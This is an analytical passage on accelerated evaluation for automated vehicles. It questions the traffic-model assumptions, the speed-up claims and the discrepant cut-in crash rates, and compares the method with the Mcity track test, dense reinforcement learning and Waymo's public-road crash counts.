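In both the cut-in and car-following studies, the accelerated estimates converged to the crude ones. Zhao and colleagues took this as evidence that their method is unbiased. The comparison is a useful check because an error in the likelihood ratios would probably have made the estimates disagree. So would a large group of crashes that the accelerated distribution had missed, since crude simulation does not rely on a guess about which conditions are dangerous. The piecewise study lacks this check because nobody ran the 55 million crude simulations. Its two accelerated distributions gave similar answers, but both could have missed the same crashes.

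Agreement between the two simulations is not evidence that the traffic model is right, because both use it. If the fitted curve makes very close cut-ins ten times too common, both will converge to the same inflated crash rate. Zhao and colleagues compared 17 families of distributions and found that a Pareto and an exponential fitted the inverse time to collision almost equally well, with scores 0.23% apart. They chose the exponential because it was simpler, but the two distributions have very different tails, which is where the crashes come from.

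The group's own results suggest how much the choice of fitted curves could matter. In the first cut-in study, crude simulation stopped after 6.13 million runs. With about 41 crashes, that implies one crash in 150,000 cut-ins. The piecewise study used the same set of recorded lane changes but estimated one in 1.35 million, a rate nine times lower. This difference is far larger than the error bar of plus or minus 20% that each study aimed for, and Huang and colleagues do not explain it. The simulated cars may have had different settings, but the new curves are an obvious possible cause.

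At one cut-in per 7.64 miles, the older estimate implies a crash every 1.1 million miles and the newer one a crash every 10 million. Zhao and colleagues cite a figure of 240,000 to 610,000 reported lane-change crashes a year in the United States, which is one per 5 to 12 million miles at 2013 mileage. The comparison is loose, because the national count covers human drivers, includes other kinds of lane-change crash and omits unreported ones. Still, the older estimate looks high for a car with an emergency brake, and comparing accelerated runs with crude ones could not have revealed this.

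### From run counts to public claims

The cut-in paper gave a speed-up range of 2,000 to 20,000, rounded from its mileage factors. The car-following paper gave a range of 300 to 100,000, based on its run counts for conflicts and crashes. Zhao then used the wider range in the dissertation's abstract to describe the simulation results as a whole. However, the cut-in study's factors based on run counts are 16, 106 and 169, all below the range's lower end of 300.

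The car-following paper and the dissertation also express the speed-up range in miles, with 1,000 accelerated miles exposing a vehicle to challenges that would take 300,000 to 100 million miles to meet on the road. The factors describe only how quickly a test can estimate one rate in one kind of encounter, so 1,000 simulated miles behind an erratic driver do not expose a car to the pedestrians, junctions and bad weather it would meet in 100 million real miles.

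Mcity said in the title of its 2017 announcement that the new method could cut validation costs by 99.9%. A cut of that size corresponds to a thousandfold speed-up, well inside the published range. But the simulation studies measured miles and runs, not costs. A company would still have to pay for collecting the driving data, building the traffic model and testing the sensors. For cut-in conflicts, the method reduced the number of simulated encounters by 94%, or by at most about 77% when the search is included.

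## Evidence from real driving, test tracks and public roads

Accelerated evaluation estimates the crash rate in modelled traffic, so its results apply to the road only if the model describes real drivers well, including the dangerous ones. Zhao acknowledged that human behaviour in emergencies was hard to model even with millions of miles of recordings.

### Hard braking in the car-following model

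The car-following model makes hard braking far too rare because the lead car's acceleration follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of only about 0.75 metres per second squared. The random term added at each step has a standard deviation of 0.39, and 85% of each acceleration carries over to the next step, which widens the spread to 0.75.

Real drivers sometimes do. Peng (2020), in *Conducting the Mcity ABC Test*, cites figures from his earlier study of 107 drivers and 110,000 miles. The table compares these figures with what the model's published parameters imply.

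| Deceleration | Share of braking harder than this, recorded | Share implied by the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.23g | 1 in 100 | 1 in 360 |
| 0.41g | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 11 million |
| 0.65g | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 40 quadrillion |

The comparison is rough because the older study covered different drivers and trips, and the model describes only cars that someone was following steadily. But these differences are unlikely to explain a 10,000-fold gap at 0.41g.

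The accelerated simulations included severe braking, which often caused the crashes. But the likelihood ratio weights each crash by how probable the braking is in the natural model, and that probability is close to zero. The published car-following crash rate is therefore probably too low.

Zhao tested how much the crash rate depends on the size of the random term by varying the term's standard deviation, apparently by up to 10% in each direction. He found that the crash rate "varies exponentially" with the standard deviation and concluded that an accurate driver model was crucial.

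A rough calculation suggests the size of the effect. Crude simulation took 430 million runs, which at about 41 crashes means one crash per 10 million runs. In a normal distribution, an event that rare lies 5.2 standard deviations from the mean. Raising the standard deviation by 10% makes it about 11 times as likely, and lowering it by 10% makes it about 27 times less likely.

The model also uses the same standard deviation for every driver, although Zhao interprets a larger value as more aggressive driving. By the same calculation, if one driver in ten had a standard deviation 20% above everyone else's, the overall crash rate would rise about eightfold. The recordings come from about 100 drivers in Ann Arbor, a small sample for learning how the most aggressive drivers behave, even in that city.

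### Assumptions about cut-ins

The cut-in model treats range and time to collision as independent once the other car's speed is known. Zhao and colleagues based this on plots in which time to collision looked much the same at different ranges. But most points in such plots are ordinary lane changes, and the crashes come from rare combinations of these variables.

Suppose one cut-in in 1,000 is very close and one in 1,000 has a very short time to collision. If the two are independent, both happen together once in a million cut-ins. If 5% of the very close cut-ins also have a very short time to collision, the combination happens once in 20,000, or 50 times as often. Assuming independence could also overstate how often the two coincide, since a driver squeezing into a small gap may take care to match speeds.

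The assumption that time to collision is independent of range is hard to believe at long range. It makes a time to collision of two seconds as likely at 60 metres as at 6 metres, though the closing speed would be 30 metres per second (108 km/h) at 60 metres and only 3 metres per second at 6 metres. Zhao and colleagues cut off their distributions at the limits of the data, which should remove impossible speeds but leaves some unlikely ones.

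Measurement error is probably less of a problem, because the camera's error shrinks quickly as the cars get closer, and the dangerous cut-ins are mostly close. A bigger simplification is the assumption that the other car holds its speed after changing lanes. Real drivers sometimes cut in and then brake, for example to reach an exit.

The error bar can include some of this uncertainty. *Evaluation Uncertainty in Data-Driven Self-Driving Testing* (2019) adapts the bootstrap, in which the tester repeatedly resamples the driving data, refits the traffic model and recalculates the crash rate. The spread of the results shows how much the limited data affect the estimate. The method reuses the original simulations with new likelihood ratios instead of running new ones for each refit. The spread does not include the error from choosing the wrong kind of curve, because every refit uses the same kind.

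### Two crash rates from the same lane changes

The first cut-in study implies about 6.7 crashes per million cut-ins, nine times the 0.74 implied by Huang and colleagues' piecewise study of the same lane changes.

The new piecewise curves could easily account for the drop in the crash rate from 6.7 to 0.74 per million. If we assume, for simplicity, that a crash depends only on whether the inverse time to collision exceeds some threshold, and that the distribution of this inverse has an exponential tail, then reducing the mean of that exponential by 16% would be enough to produce the drop.

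But in this simplified picture, the crash rate also falls ninefold if the car is slightly better and can cope with a time to collision 16% shorter. The first study gives the settings of its simulated car. Huang and colleagues give none in the 2016 conference version of the piecewise study, and the 2017 version does not describe the car at all, so readers cannot tell from the papers whether the two cars match.

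Huang and colleagues compared their piecewise method with a single exponential and got similar crash rates from both. The caption refers to two "accelerated distributions", which suggests that both sets of runs used the new traffic model and differed only in how they sampled from it. If the single-exponential runs instead used the old traffic model, the similar rates would rule out the curves as the cause and make the car the likely one.

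The papers also give different mileages for the driving that produced the lane changes. Zhao and colleagues say 1.33 million miles, and Huang and colleagues say more than 2 million. Using the higher figure changes the rate of closing cut-ins from one per 7.64 miles to one per 11.5 miles, and the newer crash estimate from one per 10 million miles to one per 16 million.

### What the simulated road leaves out

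Zhao's dissertation lists five things that can make driving hard for an automated vehicle:

- poor conditions for sensors, such as fog, snow or low light
- signals that are hard to interpret, such as hand gestures and eye contact
- aggressive behaviour by other road users
- difficult decisions, for example with several threats at once
- reduced control, for example on a slippery road

The simulations cover only aggressive behaviour by one other car at a time. Of the five leading types of encounter in collisions between vehicles, they cover two and omit left turns, crossing traffic and oncoming traffic. They also omit pedestrians and crashes that involve no other vehicle.

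In the simulation, other drivers do not react to the automated vehicle. In the cut-in study, the automated vehicle starts with the speed and gap that a human driver had when the other car crossed the lane marking. A cautious automated vehicle might have slowed down earlier or left a larger gap, which the simulation does not account for. Such a vehicle might also tempt more people to cut in.

The main studies count only collisions with the vehicle ahead. Peng noted in 2020 that early figures showed automated vehicles in more crashes than human-driven ones, mostly because other vehicles hit them from behind or sideswiped them. Often the automated vehicle had stopped completely. He suggested that the higher figures might arise because people under-report minor crashes, automated vehicles behave in ways other drivers do not expect, or some drivers bully them. Zhao's early three-car simulation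 included a driver behind, but the importance-sampling studies left that driver out.

### From sampled encounters to a test track

Peng proposed the Mcity ABC test for real vehicles after the fatal Uber crash. The letters stand for accelerated evaluation, behaviour competence and corner cases. He wanted to run the whole test on a track because companies use incompatible simulators and guard their software.

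Accelerated evaluation would cover car-following, lane changes and left turns. These account for seven of the top ten entries on a US government list of situations that precede crashes between vehicles. Peng added the other two parts to cover more of the situations a vehicle might meet.

Mcity compiled 50 scenarios for testing behaviour competence, including roundabouts, school buses and people directing traffic. Thirty-five of them fit on Mcity's track, and 16 suit slow shuttles on fixed routes. Corner cases, such as a black car on a dark night for a vehicle that relies on cameras, are deliberately extreme and fixed in advance.

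In 2020 Peng explained how to turn recorded behaviour into track tests, using cut-ins, unprotected left turns and pedestrian crossings as examples. The tester fits a statistical model to thousands of real encounters, then sorts the possible encounters by how quickly the tested vehicle would have to react and how hard it would have to brake. The hardest avoidable case requires a reaction within 0.2 seconds and braking at 0.65g. Hard cases become moderate at 0.4 seconds and 0.41g, and moderate cases become easy at 0.6 seconds and 0.23g.

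For example, suppose a pedestrian steps in front of a car travelling at 40 km/h and stays there. By these limits, the crash is unavoidable if the pedestrian is less than about 12 metres away. The case is hard from 12 to 20 metres, moderate from 20 to 34, and easy beyond that. The tester discards the unavoidable cases and those in which the car doesn't need to react, then draws the same number of hard, moderate and easy cases for every vehicle.

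Running a case requires precise timing, so both vehicles have accurate satellite positioning and exchange their positions and speeds by radio. A controller adjusts the other vehicle so it reaches the meeting point at the right moment and relative speed, whatever the tested vehicle does. Mcity had three automated vehicles that could play either role, and moving platforms for dummy pedestrians and cyclists.

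A vehicle fails on safety if it comes closer than an agreed limit. Peng also wanted to rate "roadmanship", or how normally the vehicle drives, with up to five stars. In 2,000 recorded left turns at one junction, every driver refused gaps shorter than 3 seconds and accepted gaps longer than 7.5 seconds. A vehicle that waits for much longer gaps may be safe, but it holds up traffic.

These scores are not crash rates, because hard cases are rare on the road and giving them a fixed share of the runs exaggerates their frequency. The tester would have to weight the results to correct for this. Peng's 2019 example also has only 30 cut-ins per vehicle, so a vehicle that passes all 30 could still fail nearly one in ten such cases, at 95% confidence.

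In simulation, estimating the conflict rate for cut-ins took 364 accelerated runs, and estimating the crash rate took at least 7,840, not counting the search for a good distribution to sample from. On a test track, at one run every five minutes, the conflict estimate would take about 30 hours and the crash estimate about 27 days of nonstop driving. Peng wanted testing to take weeks, so estimating conflict rates on a track looks feasible. Estimating crash rates would require round-the-clock driving and a supply of replacement cars.

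Peng planned to demonstrate the test on a non-commercial automated vehicle that Michigan had developed. According to the University of Michigan's *First demonstration of Mcity’s test concept for highly automated vehicles* (2021), the audience saw seven of the 50 behaviour-competence scenarios. The university's *Virtual demo of Mcity’s test concept for highly automated vehicles* also announces a behaviour-competence demonstration, and adds that much of the method would carry over to the other two parts of the test. A follow-up project that Mcity listed for 2022 aimed to improve how test cases are generated and scored. This work showed how to stage the encounters, but neither of Peng's white papers reports a crash rate or any other result for a real vehicle.

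### Traffic with many vehicles

Henry Liu's group at Michigan extended the approach to busier traffic. This is harder because the likelihood ratio is a product with one factor for every altered vehicle at every time step. If each factor averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, altering one car for ten steps gives an average squared likelihood ratio of about 1.1, while altering ten cars for 100 steps multiplies 1,000 factors and raises that average to about 21,000.

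In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2023) left the behavior of most of the traffic unchanged and trained a neural network to choose when a nearby car should make a dangerous move. To make the training practical, they removed the long stretches of driving in which nothing dangerous could happen and joined the remaining ones together. They then corrected the results with likelihood ratios, as in Peng's method.

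"Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles" (2023) describes tests of a real automated car on highway and urban tracks, with simulated vehicles around it, and reports that evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. These tests go further than Peng's simulations because a physical car had to respond to several other vehicles over a longer drive. But its sensors did not have to detect real traffic, and the estimated crash rate still depends on the model of human drivers.

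### Counting crashes on public roads

Driverless taxis have now covered enough miles to make direct counting practical for some kinds of crash. Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues (2025), all at the driverless-taxi company Waymo, compared crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with human crash rates in the same areas. Their peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, found 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse, and significantly fewer that caused any injury or set off an airbag. The comparison depends on how well the human figures match Waymo's roads and reporting, but the differences are large.

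This mileage is enough to show that the serious-injury rate is lower, but not to measure it precisely. The fatal crash rate is even harder to measure, because human drivers would have had about 0.6 fatal crashes over the same distance at the 2013 national rate. Peng's group set a precision standard that requires 4 billion miles, which would take 20 years for a fleet driving 200 million miles a year.

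Direct crash counts are also unavailable for a vehicle that is not yet on the road, and they combine results from different software versions. Huang and colleagues pointed out that Google and Tesla kept updating their software as the miles accumulated, so the newest version had driven far fewer miles than the total.

Testing accelerated evaluation would require predicting a fleet's crash rate in advance and comparing the prediction with the fleet's record. The Waymo results are not such a test, and Peng's group could not run one in its main studies because the automated vehicles in them existed only in simulation.

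Peng hoped that the ABC test would become a voluntary standard. In 2020 he wrote that the US government asked developers only for a voluntary safety report, which few had submitted, and that nobody had to verify a vehicle's safety independently before it went on public roads. No regulator appears to require accelerated evaluation. A regulator that did would have to specify the traffic model as well as the method. Otherwise, two laboratories could test the same car on the same recordings and report crash rates that differ ninefold, if the choice of curves explains the gap between the two cut-in studies.
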